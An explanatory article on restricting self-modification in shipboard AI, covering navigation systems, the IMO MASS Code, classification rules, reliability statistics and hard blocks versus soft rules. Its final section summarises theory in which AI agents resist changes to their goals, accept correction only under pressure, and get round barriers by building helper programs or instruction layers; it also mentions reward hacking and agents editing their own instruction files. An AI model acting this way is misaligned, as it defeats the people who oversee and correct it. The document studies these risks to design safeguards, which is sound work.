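# Self-modification restrictions on shipboard AI: how they are designed and why they are hard blocks

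## Shipboard AI systems and what it means for one to modify itself

Shipboard AI is software that perceives, decides or acts using learned or programmed methods, either on board a ship or while controlling one from shore. Ships use it to keep lookout through cameras, warn of collisions, steer along a route and monitor engines for signs of failure. Self-modification is a lasting change that such a system makes, without human approval, to its own code, learned parameters, objectives, limits or stored instructions. A self-modification restriction prevents such changes through either a rule that the software has to follow or a hard block, which is hardware or software that the restricted system cannot write to.

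The words "without human approval" are an important part of the definition because ships' software changes often and for good reasons. Suppliers correct faults and retrain models, and shipping companies install the results. The restriction rules out changes that the ship starts to rely on before anyone entitled to judge them has seen them. Nearly all the evidence about AI systems that alter themselves comes from software agents on land, so anyone designing the restriction for a ship has to argue partly by analogy.

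### What AI does on ships in 2026

Avikus, a subsidiary of the South Korean shipbuilding group HD Hyundai, sells a navigation system under the name HiNAS Control. It detects vessels and obstacles, and it can control the ship's heading and engine speed through the autopilot and the bridge manoeuvring system. PortNews' *Hong Kong shipowner Cido picks autonomous navigation for 20 China-built car carriers* gives route following, collision avoidance and voyage optimisation as its functions; the ships in that order are due from 2027. HD Hyundai already fits Avikus's system as standard on its new ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*, and the classification society DNV has given it type approval, meaning approval of the product's design. (A classification society sets technical rules for ships and inspects them, often on behalf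 of governments.)

Officers on the bridge normally supervise a system of this kind. In June 2026, however, Avikus began studying a "conditional unmanned bridge" for a 325,000-tonne ore carrier with its parent group's shipyard, the shipowner Polaris Shipping and the classification society ABS. The bridge would be empty on open-ocean passages where traffic is light. Polaris is using the ship's operating data to work out when the bridge could be left unmanned, taking crew response times into account. At its launch the project was a design study, and no ship had yet sailed with an empty bridge as part of it.

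Japan has gone furthest in commercial service. The container ship Genbu, about 134 metres long, began carrying general cargo between Kobe and Tokyo on 30 January 2026 with automated steering, automatic berthing and remote engine monitoring. *自動運航船「げんぶ」、世界初の商用運航開始* (森脇, 2026) rates its automation as equivalent to Level 4 for self-driving cars, at which the vehicle drives itself within defined conditions. Ikous manages the ship and Suzuyo Marine operates it. Staff ashore monitor it by satellite from a Fleet Operation Center in Nishinomiya, and a second centre, on a trailer, can do the same work from elsewhere on the coast. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* lists Genbu as one of four ships in the same project approved for commercial operation. On 27 March the Nishinomiya centre showed the press that it could support Genbu and a passenger ferry at the same time. When one shore system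 serves several ships, a fault introduced by a software change could affect more than one of them.

Far more vessels use AI as a lookout. Orca AI, an Israeli company, had its equipment on around 1,000 ships by the end of 2025. A camera unit detects and classifies vessels and other objects, including some that do not broadcast their position, and shore teams use the recorded data to review incidents and train crews. PortNews' *Singapore shipowner Eastern Pacific Shipping expands Orca AI navigation system* reported that close encounters per 1,000 nautical miles fell by 48% in a trial on five of the shipowner's vessels. That figure comes from Orca AI, which sells the system, and crews may also have steered more carefully because people ashore would review their close encounters.

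Some designs fall between a lookout and an automatic helmsman. *SEA.AI and Anschütz to Fuse Machine Vision into Autonomics*, by two German-market suppliers, describes one in which a camera spots an unlit fishing boat at night, the navigation software proposes a course change that complies with the international collision regulations, and the officer on watch confirms it. Kei (2026), writing in *MASS Momentum* as a vice president of ABS, expects owners to begin with decision support and add autonomy in steps as experience grows.

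Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a classification society's guidance note, grades automation by degree. At A1 the system only recommends. At A2 it acts after an operator's explicit approval, at A3 it acts without approval but keeps the operator informed of every decision, and at A4 it informs the operator only in an emergency. Orca AI's lookout sits at about A1 and the fishing-boat example at A2, while Genbu under way with its shore centre watching looks closest to A3. (These placings are an interpretation; Bureau Veritas grades no named products.) At higher degrees, people have less opportunity to stop an altered program from steering the ship, since an officer can reject a strange recommendation at A1 but at A3 learns of a turn only after it has begun.

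### The people and documents around the system

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The Code has applied on a non-mandatory basis since 1 July 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives July 2030 as the deadline for adopting a binding version and January 2032 as the date it enters into force. A ship falls under the Code only if its technology augments or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do and the ship's Administration considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for that technology. Even so, the Code supplies most of the vocabulary that designers and inspectors now share.

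The Administration is the government of the state whose flag the ship flies. It approves the ship and issues its certificates, or lets a recognised organisation, normally a classification society, issue them. Genbu shows the sequence, although Japan approved it before the Code existed. The Japanese society ClassNK certified its autonomous navigation on 26 January, and the transport ministry passed the ship two days later. ClassNK also gave the ship a notation, a formal mark in its class record. MarineLink's *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship* (2026) explains that the notation identifies ships whose autonomous navigation system the society has approved. In a later project with a typical division of labour, the shipyard HD Hyundai Samho designs the ship, Avikus supplies HiNAS Control, and ClassNK reviews the design against its own guidelines.

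Every ship under the Code should have one human master responsible for it at any time, in every mode of operation, with the means to intervene. The master may work ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. A remote operations centre is a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. Bureau Veritas adds two commercial roles. The provider develops an AI system, and the deployer adapts, operates and supervises it. One firm may hold both roles.

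The Concept of Operations (ConOps) describes what the ship and its systems are meant to do, and how. It is the base document for approval. The Operational Design Domain (ODD) covers a single system and describes the conditions in which it is designed to work. Bureau Veritas gives a sample ODD for a collision-avoidance system that requires visibility above two nautical miles, usable data from at least 90% of sensor coverage, and no extreme weather within 200 nautical miles. The ship as a whole has an Operational Envelope, which includes the ODDs of its systems. If fog puts the camera system outside its ODD, the ship may still be able to stay inside its envelope by using radar and reducing speed. IMO calls this a degraded state. If the ship can no longer stay inside the envelope, it enters a fallback state, which its designers must have defined and tested beforehand.

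In the Bureau Veritas sample, the fallback is a change to manual control. This requires someone who can reach the controls, which is why Polaris needs information on how fast its crew can get to the bridge.

### The parts of one system

A collision-avoidance system works in stages. A camera records the scene around the ship, and a processing unit cleans up the image. A learned model then marks possible targets in it. Other software combines the possible targets with radar and position data, predicts where each will go, compares possible manoeuvres, and either advises the officer or sends a heading to the autopilot. Changes to different parts of this chain have different effects.

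| Part | What it does in collision avoidance | What changing it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar, lidar and satellite receivers supply the raw data | Software cannot rebuild a camera, but it can alter a calibration or ignore an input, and every later stage then works from a different picture |
| Code | The program cleans data, tracks targets and sends commands | Any behaviour can change, including the way the program treats its other parts |
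| Learned parameters | Numbers set in training turn an image into "fishing boat" or "no target" | Detection can shift in conditions that nobody meant to touch, and reading the numbers does not reveal how |
| Objective | A score ranks the possible manoeuvres | Perception stays as good as before, but the ship uses it for a different trade-off |
| Safety limits | Fixed values bound passing distance, rudder angle or acceptable confidence | The system goes on acting where it used to stop or hand over |
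| Stored memory or instructions | The voyage plan, standing orders and saved notes guide later decisions | Behaviour changes although every program file is identical |
| Independent monitor | A simple, separate system checks outputs against fixed limits and can overrule them | The ship loses the check on all the other parts |
| Logs | Records show inputs, actions, faults and software versions | The ship behaves as before, but investigators can no longer establish what happened |

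The objective is the easiest part to underrate, because changing one number in it can change the manoeuvre. Suppose the software scores each manoeuvre by the sum *J* = *w*₁ × risk + *w*₂ × fuel and picks the lowest score. A wide turn has risk 1 and fuel cost 4; a tight one has risk 3 and fuel cost 1. With *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 1, the wide turn scores 6 and the tight turn 7, so the ship takes the wide turn and gives the other vessel plenty of room. Raising *w*₂ to 2 changes the scores to 10 and 8, so the ship takes the tight turn, even though its cameras, detection model and predictions are unchanged.

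Some systems have no separate objective on board to edit. In reinforcement learning, engineers train a model by rewarding good sequences of decisions and penalising bad ones, and the ship may carry only the parameters that this training produced. A change in what the system pursues would then have to come through those parameters, where it is much harder to see.

A sample operating log from Bureau Veritas lists three criteria for a running system: a delay of at most 1.5 seconds, an error rate of at most 0.08, and confidence of at least 80%. When a value falls outside its accepted range, an automatic safeguard should respond, for instance by alerting the operator or suspending autonomous action. If someone lowered the confidence criterion to 60%, the system would steer on detections that had previously made it hand over control, and it would still report normal operation. Under the MASS Code,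 an autonomous system should also be able to detect whether it is still inside its ODD. That test is software with thresholds too, and loosening a threshold would widen the domain in practice while the approved document stayed the same.

Although logs don't steer the ship, a system that could rewrite them could hide a change to any other part of itself, or lose the record of one by accident. IMO recommends keeping logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to restore a complete record of operations, including automated decisions.

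### Four kinds of change

People use "learning", "adapting" and "updating" loosely for several different things, and an example of a single fault can show how they differ. In a sample incident report from Bureau Veritas, severe weather fills the radar picture with noise, the collision-avoidance system raises a false warning, and the crew switch to manual control. Something should change before the next storm, and the possible changes differ in what is changed and who changes it.

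An officer could adjust a setting, such as the radar's noise filter, within the range that the supplier provided and tested. This does not change the program or the learned model, and the officer can reverse the adjustment afterwards. Software can make some of these adjustments by itself. This is called bounded adaptation when the software may alter only named parameters, within limits that engineers fixed and tested beforehand.

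The supplier could send an update. Bureau Veritas suggests two corrective actions for this incident, a better radar filter and a model retrained on noisy data. Its sample maintenance report shows the process for a different improvement to the same sort of system, a detection model retrained to find small vessels at night and in moderate fog. Operators receive notice on 7 January, the update takes twelve and a half minutes on 15 January, and the record includes a new evaluation, validation and risk assessment. The ship then sails with a different model, but the change is authorised because people chose and tested it.

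The model could also learn in service. Bureau Veritas defines continuous learning as a model continuing to update on new data. A frozen model's parameters, by contrast, stay fixed while the ship uses it. A continuously learning system would use the storm data to adjust its own parameters until the false warnings stopped. It might learn to recognise rain, but it might also learn to discount weak echoes in general, including those from small wooden boats. Bureau Veritas does not rule out the method, but recommends that a qualified human expert supervise it continuously.

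The system could instead rewrite itself. It could edit the radar filter's code, raise its own warning threshold, or add a stored instruction to disregard such alarms in heavy rain, and then keep running with the change. The change might even be correct, but nobody outside the system would have chosen it, and the crew might see no sign of it until an alarm failed to sound.

Learning in service and rewriting overlap. If new parameters take effect before any person has approved them, the change meets the definition of self-modification, however routine the method. The two still differ, because a learning routine alters parameters by a rule that engineers installed, whereas a system that can edit its own files may also be able to alter that rule. Updates can also be hard to classify. In one Bureau Veritas example, a ship exchanges model updates and performance logs with a cloud service by satellite.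 If staff ashore test and release each update, this is ordinary maintenance. If an AI system ashore wrote the update and released it to the ship without review, the update would be unauthorised.

Many changes in a shipboard system are not self-modification. A collision-avoidance system continually updates its picture of surrounding traffic and discards it once the traffic has passed. These updates don't change the system in any lasting way, so it will handle the next ship exactly as it handled the last.

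### Could present systems rewrite themselves?

Most navigation systems are probably not designed to modify themselves. The functions that Avikus and Orca AI have announced are detecting, classifying, steering and analysing, not writing new program code. A conventional product of this type runs the program that its supplier installed. This is only limited reassurance, because a system with no routine for changing a file may still have permission to change it. Software often runs with wider access than it needs, and a fault or an intruder can change files through that access even if the designers never used it.

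Agents built on language models make the question practical. In these agents, a language model, trained to produce text, chooses the next step, and ordinary software tools carry it out. The tools often include one for reading and writing files. The agents' instructions and the notes they save between tasks are commonly plain text, so an agent with write access to the right folder can change its own future behaviour with the same tool it uses to draft a report, without special programming skill. The public descriptions of the ships and products above give no indication of such an agent at the helm. Owners could more easily use one for voyage planning, maintenance records or the software that configures other systems, and from there it might gain access to settings that navigation depends on.

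Bureau Veritas's guidance note expressly excludes language models and symbolic AI, the older kind that works by fixed if-then rules. An owner who wanted to install a language-model agent could borrow the note's methods but could not claim that the note covers the agent.

("Agent" is an awkward word at sea. In the MASS Code it means whoever or whatever performs or supervises a control action, human or software, so an officer on watch is an agent too. In discussions of AI it usually means software that chooses its own steps towards a goal.)

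### Hard blocks and soft restrictions

A soft restriction works only if the system follows it. Suppose a shipping company uses a language-model assistant to improve routes and instructs it never to alter the voyage plan without asking the master, but still gives it write access to the plan. Even if the assistant obeys on every voyage for years, a misread instruction, a misleading message in its input or an edit to the instruction file would remove the protection. A trained disposition to leave the plan alone is also a soft restriction.

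A hard block on the same ship would keep the approved plan in storage that the assistant can read but not write to. The assistant could still propose a better route, but the proposal would go to a separate program, which would replace the stored plan only after the master approved the change at a control the assistant cannot operate. The restriction would hold whether or not the assistant understood it or agreed with it.

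IMO's wording for autonomous navigation systems is closer to the second design. Changes by such a system to the voyage plan "should not be possible" without the master's approval, and the means of overriding the system should be independent of what they control. Both provisions are recommendations for now, and neither is a general ban on software that changes itself.

Whether a block is hard also depends on which system it is meant to restrain. A technician with the right key can replace a read-only file, as the ship's maintenance requires. But the read-only setting is not a hard block against an assistant that can log in as that technician, or whose own account can turn the setting off. Designers therefore have to trace what the restricted system can write to, directly or through other programs, before they call any restriction on it a hard block.

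## Why approval covers only the version that was tested

Tests of a shipboard AI system are evidence about the version that was tested. If the program later changes, the test results and the months of trouble-free sailing are evidence about the old version, and someone has to decide how much of it still counts for the new one. That decision depends partly on statistics and partly on the rules that Administrations and classification societies apply to changed software, few of which mention self-modification by name.

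### What a failure-free record supports

Suppose a collision-avoidance system runs for *T* hours without a dangerous failure, such as a turn towards a vessel it should have avoided. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, since a rare fault may not have appeared yet. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), which is about 5% when λ*T* = 3. A system with a failure rate above 3/*T* would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of running that long without one, so engineers can put the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/*T*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

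If a system runs unchanged for 30,000 hours without failure, its record supports a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 hours (3 divided by the hours run). A system that modifies itself every week never accumulates more than 168 hours on any version, so the same calculation supports a limit of only 3/168, or about 0.018 failures per hour, which is about 180 times weaker.

| Failure-free time on one version | 95% upper bound per hour | The same bound as an interval |
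|---|---|---|
| 30,000 hours (about 3.4 years) | 0.0001 | One failure in 10,000 hours |
| 1 year | 0.00034 | One failure in about 4 months |
| 30 days | 0.0042 | One failure in 10 days |
| 7 days | 0.018 | One failure in 56 hours |
| 1 day | 0.125 | One failure in 8 hours |

These bounds are limits on what a record can prove. The weekly system may be just as safe as the fixed one, but its record couldn't show that, and an Administration has to certify on evidence. Even the seven-day bound holds only at the end of the seventh day, because each new version starts with no record.

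A fleet can gather hours faster, as long as every ship runs the same version. One hundred ships log 16,800 hours in a week, enough for a bound of about 0.00018. But if the fleet changes its software every Monday, the evidence is complete only on Sunday night, just before the version is replaced. If each ship learns separately from its own waters, the fleet has a hundred different versions, each with at most a week's record.

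The calculation also assumes that the test hours resemble later service. Thirty thousand quiet hours in the middle of the Pacific are weak evidence of how the system will perform on the approaches to Kobe. The numerator of 3 applies only if the test recorded no failures, and a single failure raises it to about 4.7.

The argument comes from work on aircraft and other systems where a software fault can kill people. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that testing could not establish failure rates as low as one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years on a single copy. Running several separately written programs side by side did not solve the problem, because nobody could show that they would fail independently.

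Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, expressed a similar limit as a prediction. If the operating record is the only evidence of the failure rate, a system that has run for *t* hours without failure has roughly an even chance of running for another *t* hours without one. This prediction holds only if the software stays the same.

When a system changes often, even much more modest reliability targets become hard to demonstrate by testing. A long test programme can show that a fixed system fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, but if the system changes every week, no version runs long enough to come close to showing this through running time alone.

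### Whether a changed system can keep part of its record

The factor of 180 assumes that no credit carries over from one version to the next. Engineers can reasonably object that this is too harsh. If an update changes only the wording of an alarm, they can compare the two versions, confirm that the steering code is identical and check that no data flows from the alarm text to the rudder. Nearly all of the 30,000 hours would then still count.

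A rough calculation shows how much such analysis can help. Suppose reviewers think there is a 99% chance that a change does not affect safety, and their only other evidence about the new version is one week without failures. Weighting the original bound by 99% and the one-week bound by 1% gives 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.018, or about 0.00028 failures per hour. (This treats the bounds as actual rates, so it is an illustration and not a formal confidence limit.) The result is less than three times the original bound. But the analysis gives less assurance as changes accumulate. After 52 weekly changes, each with a 99% chance of being harmless, the chance that all of them were harmless is 0.99^52, or 59%.

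Learned models are harder to analyse in this way, because reading their parameters does not reveal how retraining has changed their behaviour. Most of the evidence for approving the new version therefore has to come from testing it again.

A model may also pass by only a small margin. In a sample evaluation report from Bureau Veritas, a detection model scores 0.905 for accuracy on test data, against a minimum of 0.90. Its accuracy on inputs unlike its training data averages 0.82, against a minimum of 0.80. These figures are illustrative, but with margins this small, a slight change to the model's parameters could put it below the standard required for approval.

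The crew might not notice if the system became less accurate. Measuring accuracy requires the right answers, which are seldom available for every object in view while a ship is under way. The system can continuously log its own confidence, but a model can be highly confident in a wrong answer. Bureau Veritas uses the term "silent failure" for a model that fails without errors, alerts or detectable anomalies.

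So credit can carry over, but only if someone examines the change before the ship relies on it. Self-modification by definition skips that examination, so the objection is a good argument for authorised changes but a weak one for letting a system change itself.

A better argument for learning in service is that a fixed model's record also loses value. Traffic patterns shift, new types of vessel appear and camera lenses age. Bureau Veritas calls the gradual decline in a model's performance "model decay". After a marked loss of performance or a move to a new operating environment, Bureau Veritas may call for a new risk assessment. Freezing a model therefore does not keep its approval sound indefinitely, but because the software has not changed, people can attribute a decline to the surroundings and decide when to retrain.

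### Software changes under the MASS Code

The MASS Code's provisions on approval and change do not expressly ban self-modification. IMO made the Code goal-based and technology neutral, and one of its objectives is to avoid unintended barriers to new uses of autonomous technology. Anyone basing a restriction on the Code has to derive it from several paragraphs, some of which support it much better than others.

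Paragraph 4.2 of the Code defines autonomous processes as ones "designed and verified" to determine control actions without human intervention, under specified conditions. Verification means testing and evaluation at a particular stage of development. On a strict reading, a system that rewrites its avoidance routine in March is no longer the one engineers verified in January, so it no longer meets the Code's definition of autonomous. This reading probably relies too heavily on a definition, which imposes no duty. A supplier could also argue that engineers had verified the whole learning process, including its ability to change.

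The provisions on change offer more, although they have gaps. A detection model that keeps learning in service might gradually come to ignore small craft. Under paragraph 8.2.5, the ConOps should be re-evaluated after any hardware, software, operational or management change. The paragraph sets no minimum size, so it covers this change. But the ConOps describes functions, waters, crewing and limits in general terms, so it may still be entirely accurate after the model has changed.

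In paragraph 6.4.2, IMO recommends repeating the relevant part of the risk assessment only where new assumptions, systems or equipment alter the ConOps, so the paragraph does not apply to model drift that leaves the ConOps unchanged. Its example is a remote operations centre that takes on a second ship, which is much easier to notice than a drifting parameter. Paragraph 7.4 lists alterations to "any major characteristic" of the ship among the subjects a risk assessment might cover, but someone would still have to judge whether the model's drift was major.

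Under paragraph 5.2.2.4, surveyors should examine the ship again after major modifications to its autonomous systems, which may include software updates that could affect "compatibility, security and stability". The list omits accuracy, so the learning model could overlook wooden boats while remaining compatible with the radar, secure against intruders and free of software crashes. A change that endangered a fishing crew could therefore pass under all these paragraphs without a new risk assessment or survey.

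The certificate does not necessarily tie the approval to one version either. It comes with a record of the ship's key systems, and IMO's model form for this record has columns for an identifier, a function, a system and a description, but none for a software version. An Administration that wants to approve only version 2.1 would have to write the number in the description, or rely on design documents and the classification society's files.

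All of this also depends on someone knowing that the software has changed. A supplier that sends an update can tell the owner, but when a system changes itself, nobody has a reason to open the ConOps. The Code's provisions on change work only if changes come through people. This is a fair argument for a block, although IMO does not make it.

There is firmer support in paragraph 7.10, which says designers should eliminate hazards through inherently safe design wherever possible and mitigate those that remain. If the risk assessment identifies unauthorised change as a hazard, a design that gives the AI no means of writing to its own files comes much closer to eliminating it than a program that checks for changes afterwards. The assessors would have to identify this hazard themselves, because IMO's examples include cyber incidents and the failure of a software application, but not a working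 application that alters itself.

An Administration can go further for an individual ship. Paragraph 6.4.1 allows it to attach conditions to the ship's operation to maintain the level of safety agreed at design approval. Those conditions could require that the model stay frozen, or that the Administration consent before any new version goes into service. This is probably the most direct way to turn the Code's general aims into a definite restriction on that ship.

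Chapter 10, on software, contains several principles that are hard to reconcile with self-modification:

- Under 10.1, software should have an explicit ODD, and its use should stay within the ConOps. A system that loosened its own limits could stray outside both.
- Under 10.2 and 10.6, testing and assurance should continue throughout the software's life. A learning system could satisfy this, but only if the testing kept pace with the learning.
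- Under 10.5, software should be auditable and traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. The supplier remains answerable for a product that rewrites itself, but an auditor would find no person who chose the change or could give the reasons for it.

Chapter 15 adds a practical obstacle to self-modification, because maintenance staff should be able to isolate a system and verify it before they start work, then restart it safely when they finish. Qualified and authorised persons should establish the cause of a fault and correct it. A navigation program that repaired itself while steering would skip the isolation and take over work that IMO assigns to people.

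Paragraph 9.5, by contrast, says systems should be able to "adapt to changing environments, tasks, and user requirements" and should allow updates for technical, regulatory and future needs. Paragraph 9.7 likewise favours designs that people can expand or update. The supplier of a continuously learning system could reasonably cite 9.5, since a model that adjusts to new traffic is adapting in the ordinary sense of the word.

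But software can also adapt without making a lasting change to itself, and bounded adaptation covers some of the remaining cases. The wording on updates refers to systems that allow them, which fits changes that people supply. Paragraph 9.5 is therefore compatible with a block that allows authorised changes, though it is a strong objection to one that would prevent anyone from ever correcting a fault.

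The Code's closest thing to a prohibition is its recommendation that a navigation system should be unable to modify the voyage plan without the master's approval. This recommendation is in Part III, whose chapters an Administration may agree to waive, depending on the ConOps. The principles on approval, risk and software are in Part II and apply in all cases. Because the specific recommendation is easier to set aside than these general principles, an owner who wants the restriction to have a dependable basis should write it into the risk assessment and the conditions of approval.

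### A voluntary code that excludes warships

The whole Code is voluntary for now. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, governments will first try it out in an experience-building phase, and drafting of a mandatory version will follow in 2028. The Maritime Safety Committee is due to re-establish its working group on autonomous ships, which will prepare a framework for that phase, at its 112th session in December 2026 (IMO's invitation to members, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)*, 2026). Because the session has not yet taken place, the committee has not decided how the phase will work or what it will examine.

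This leaves time for a government to propose an explicit provision on software that changes itself. But experience may be slow to accumulate. Few commercial ships yet operate without a crew or under remote control, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). Still fewer are likely to carry models that learn in service, the case in which the present wording most needs testing.

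The Code does not apply to warships, naval auxiliaries or other ships that a government owns or operates solely for non-commercial service. Navies set their own requirements. One published example, the 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires new testing and evaluation if a weapon system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, to make sure that the system has kept its safety features and still works as intended. This is close to the principle that approval covers the tested version, and more explicit than anything in the MASS Code. But the directive governs weapons, so it doesn't show how a navy treats the navigation software of a survey ship or a tanker, and it isn't evidence of a common naval practice.

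### Classification societies

Classification societies already control changes to ordinary ship software. Their international association, IACS, publishes unified requirements that its members build into their own rules. One of these, UR E22, covers computer-based systems. IMO lists the June 2023 revision among the standards designers may use to apply the Code's software principles.

UR E22 places systems in three categories according to how dangerous a failure would be. For the more critical categories, a change after approval has to go through a documented process in which people identify the version, analyse the effects, test the result and keep a record. A system that rewrote itself would bypass that process. But UR E22 mainly addresses conventional software and does not settle how much retesting a new set of learned parameters needs. Designers also have to check whether it applies to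 their system, because much navigation equipment comes under separate IMO performance standards.

In its 2025 guidance note, Bureau Veritas recommends that a qualified person supervise any continuous learning and monitor live updates, retraining and the introduction of new data. Every update should be justified and documented, and should pass through each stage of the system's life cycle, from data checks to evaluation. If a change affects the operational context, meaning the ConOps, the Operational Envelope or the ODD, the system should be approved again.

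These recommendations are difficult to combine with fast learning, because a model that adjusted itself every minute could hardly send each adjustment through data checks, model evaluation and a new risk assessment. One workable reading is that a separate copy of the model may learn continuously, while the ship receives a new version only after the full process. Another is that supervisors approve the learning method and then watch its results. The ship would then be running parameters that nobody had tested, which is hard to reconcile with the recommendation that *all* updates pass through every stage.

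For reinforcement-learning systems, Bureau Veritas recommends more specific limits. The deployer should set the boundaries of a safe exploration zone and a maximum number of novel actions per episode (one learning run). The provider should document how the zone may expand. Bureau Veritas also recommends circuit breakers and safeguards against reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. A system that could rewrite its reward function or enlarge its exploration zone would defeat these limits, so they depend on some protection that the system cannot edit, though the note does not use the term "hard block".

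Under the note, the deployer also proposes operating thresholds, the minimum or maximum values beyond which the system counts as unreliable, and Bureau Veritas may question or reject them. The note gives a maximum error rate of 0.3 as an example of a criterion that the society might find insufficient. If the system later relaxed an accepted threshold by itself, it would be operating under a limit that the society had never agreed to. Access should be restricted to authorised personnel, which excludes the system itself.

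Besides language models, the Bureau Veritas note excludes the integration of a machine-learning system into a larger one. On a ship, a retrained detector might pass its own evaluation and still disrupt the software that plans manoeuvres, for instance by reporting distant targets earlier and in greater numbers. Approval of the retrained model would therefore be only part of the evidence needed for the ship as a whole.

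DNV, ABS, Lloyd's Register and ClassNK are not bound by another society's guidance note. An owner who wants a model to learn in service needs to find out whether the society that will class the ship allows it, preferably before the supplier settles the design.

### Functional safety and EU law

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, and the IMO refers to it for risk assessment and software quality. The standard assigns safety functions to four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. For a function in continuous use, even SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, a developer would need 300,000 failure-free hours to show this from running time alone. Developers therefore rely heavily on controlling how they design and check the software.

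The 2010 edition of Part 3 of the standard grades software techniques by safety integrity level (SIL). It marks two of them as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above: using artificial intelligence to correct faults, and dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself over the remaining hardware after a failure. At SIL 1 it makes no recommendation for or against either. "Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, because a developer may still use the technique after explaining the reasons and agreeing on them with the assessor.

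These entries concern how a system responds to faults and do not address a neural network that retrains itself on images of ships. They are still relevant because in both cases running software may enter a configuration that the assessors never examined. A designer can cite the standard as evidence of long-standing caution, but not as a rule against learning in service.

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) provides a sensible compromise for most high-risk products that keep learning. After a substantial modification, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes that a learning system makes in service do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, included them in the technical documentation and had them covered by the initial assessment. The assessment may therefore cover a described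 range of versions instead of one. Someone still has to show that the whole range is safe, which is manageable for a few bounded settings but very difficult for all the parameters of a neural network.

Marine equipment is largely outside this regime. In the text adopted in 2024, the Act's duties do not apply directly to AI in products under the Marine Equipment Directive (2014/90/EU), which covers equipment on ships that fly the flag of an EU member state. For those products, the Act mainly amends the directive. When the European Commission sets technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account if the AI is a safety component. Bureau Veritas classifies the collision-avoidance system in its sample ConOps as high risk under the Act, but that classification does not mean the Act's duties apply to the system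 in full.

These requirements include a rule on feedback loops, under which developers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. On a ship, this could happen if a model labelled water as empty because it had missed an object, then trained on that label. The rule could eventually reach ships through a marine testing standard. The provision on changes determined in advance is in a different part of the Act, which the Commission has no duty to take into account here. A supplier therefore cannot rely on it to justify a collision-avoidance system that learns at sea, and would have to persuade the Administration or the classification society to accept a similar arrangement.

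## What theory says an agent would do if it could modify itself

An owner who lists unauthorised change as a hazard in a risk assessment has to explain how it could happen. A fault or an intruder could cause it, and so could the system's own pursuit of its objective, if a changed version would score better. Theorists have studied this last possibility since about 2007. None of the work below concerns ships, and most of it describes idealised agents that weigh every option by its expected result, which real software can only approximate. It is still useful to designers because it shows which design details give an agent an incentive to rewrite itself.

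### Why an agent would usually protect its goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) set out the argument from which most later work starts. It argues that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems, whatever their design, will tend to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to improve themselves, since a faster algorithm or a better way of learning helps with almost any goal for as long as the system runs. Another is a drive to protect their goals.

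The theory represents an agent's goals as a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. When theorists write that an agent "wants" something, they mean it picks the action with the highest expected score, which is the sum of each possible outcome's score multiplied by its probability.

An agent of this kind compares possible futures using its present utility function. If someone replaces that function, a capable agent will work towards something else, and the present function gives that future a low score. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that someone tries to change so that it also plays checkers. If the robot plays ten games of chess a day and would spend half its time on checkers after the change, its present function scores the change as a drop from ten games to five, so the robot resists. The calculation doesn't include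 the owner's reasons for wanting checkers, however good they are.

The two drives can conflict, because a rewrite that makes an agent faster could also alter its goals by mistake. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, therefore predicts that such systems would study themselves closely before changing anything. They would also write out their goals so that later versions could not lose them.

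He allowed three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for storing the value zero in place of the function. The function might take up so much memory that the agent would benefit from deleting rarely used parts of it. Or an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and reveal this to deter its opponent. He thought the first two were unlikely in practice.

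His 2013 article also covers changes made under pressure. For example, a defeated military system would rather accept a modification that kept some of its original goals than be destroyed. On a ship, an agent that expected the owner to replace it might accept a correction for the same reason. Its acceptance would be poor evidence that it would accept the next correction.

Omohundro uses a theorem from economics to explain why a computer program would have a utility function. Under the theorem, an agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility can lose resources for nothing. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every trip. A self-improving system would look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them. But the theorem shows only that inconsistent preferences can waste resources, not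 that a particular program has preferences or would notice a flaw in them. A detection model that labels camera images does not compare possible futures, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to protect anything. The argument applies much better to a planning agent, provided the agent can predict what would follow from editing its own files.

Omohundro also doubted that barriers would stop a powerful system from improving itself, because it would treat them as problems to solve. It might build a separate program to do the computation it could not do itself, or add a layer of instructions on top of its own code and change only that layer. He offered no evidence about how capable a system must be before it does this, but both routes are worth checking on a ship because either would change the system's behaviour while every protected file stayed the same.

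### Two models of self-modification

Omohundro argued informally that an agent would protect its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for one kind of agent but fails for two others.

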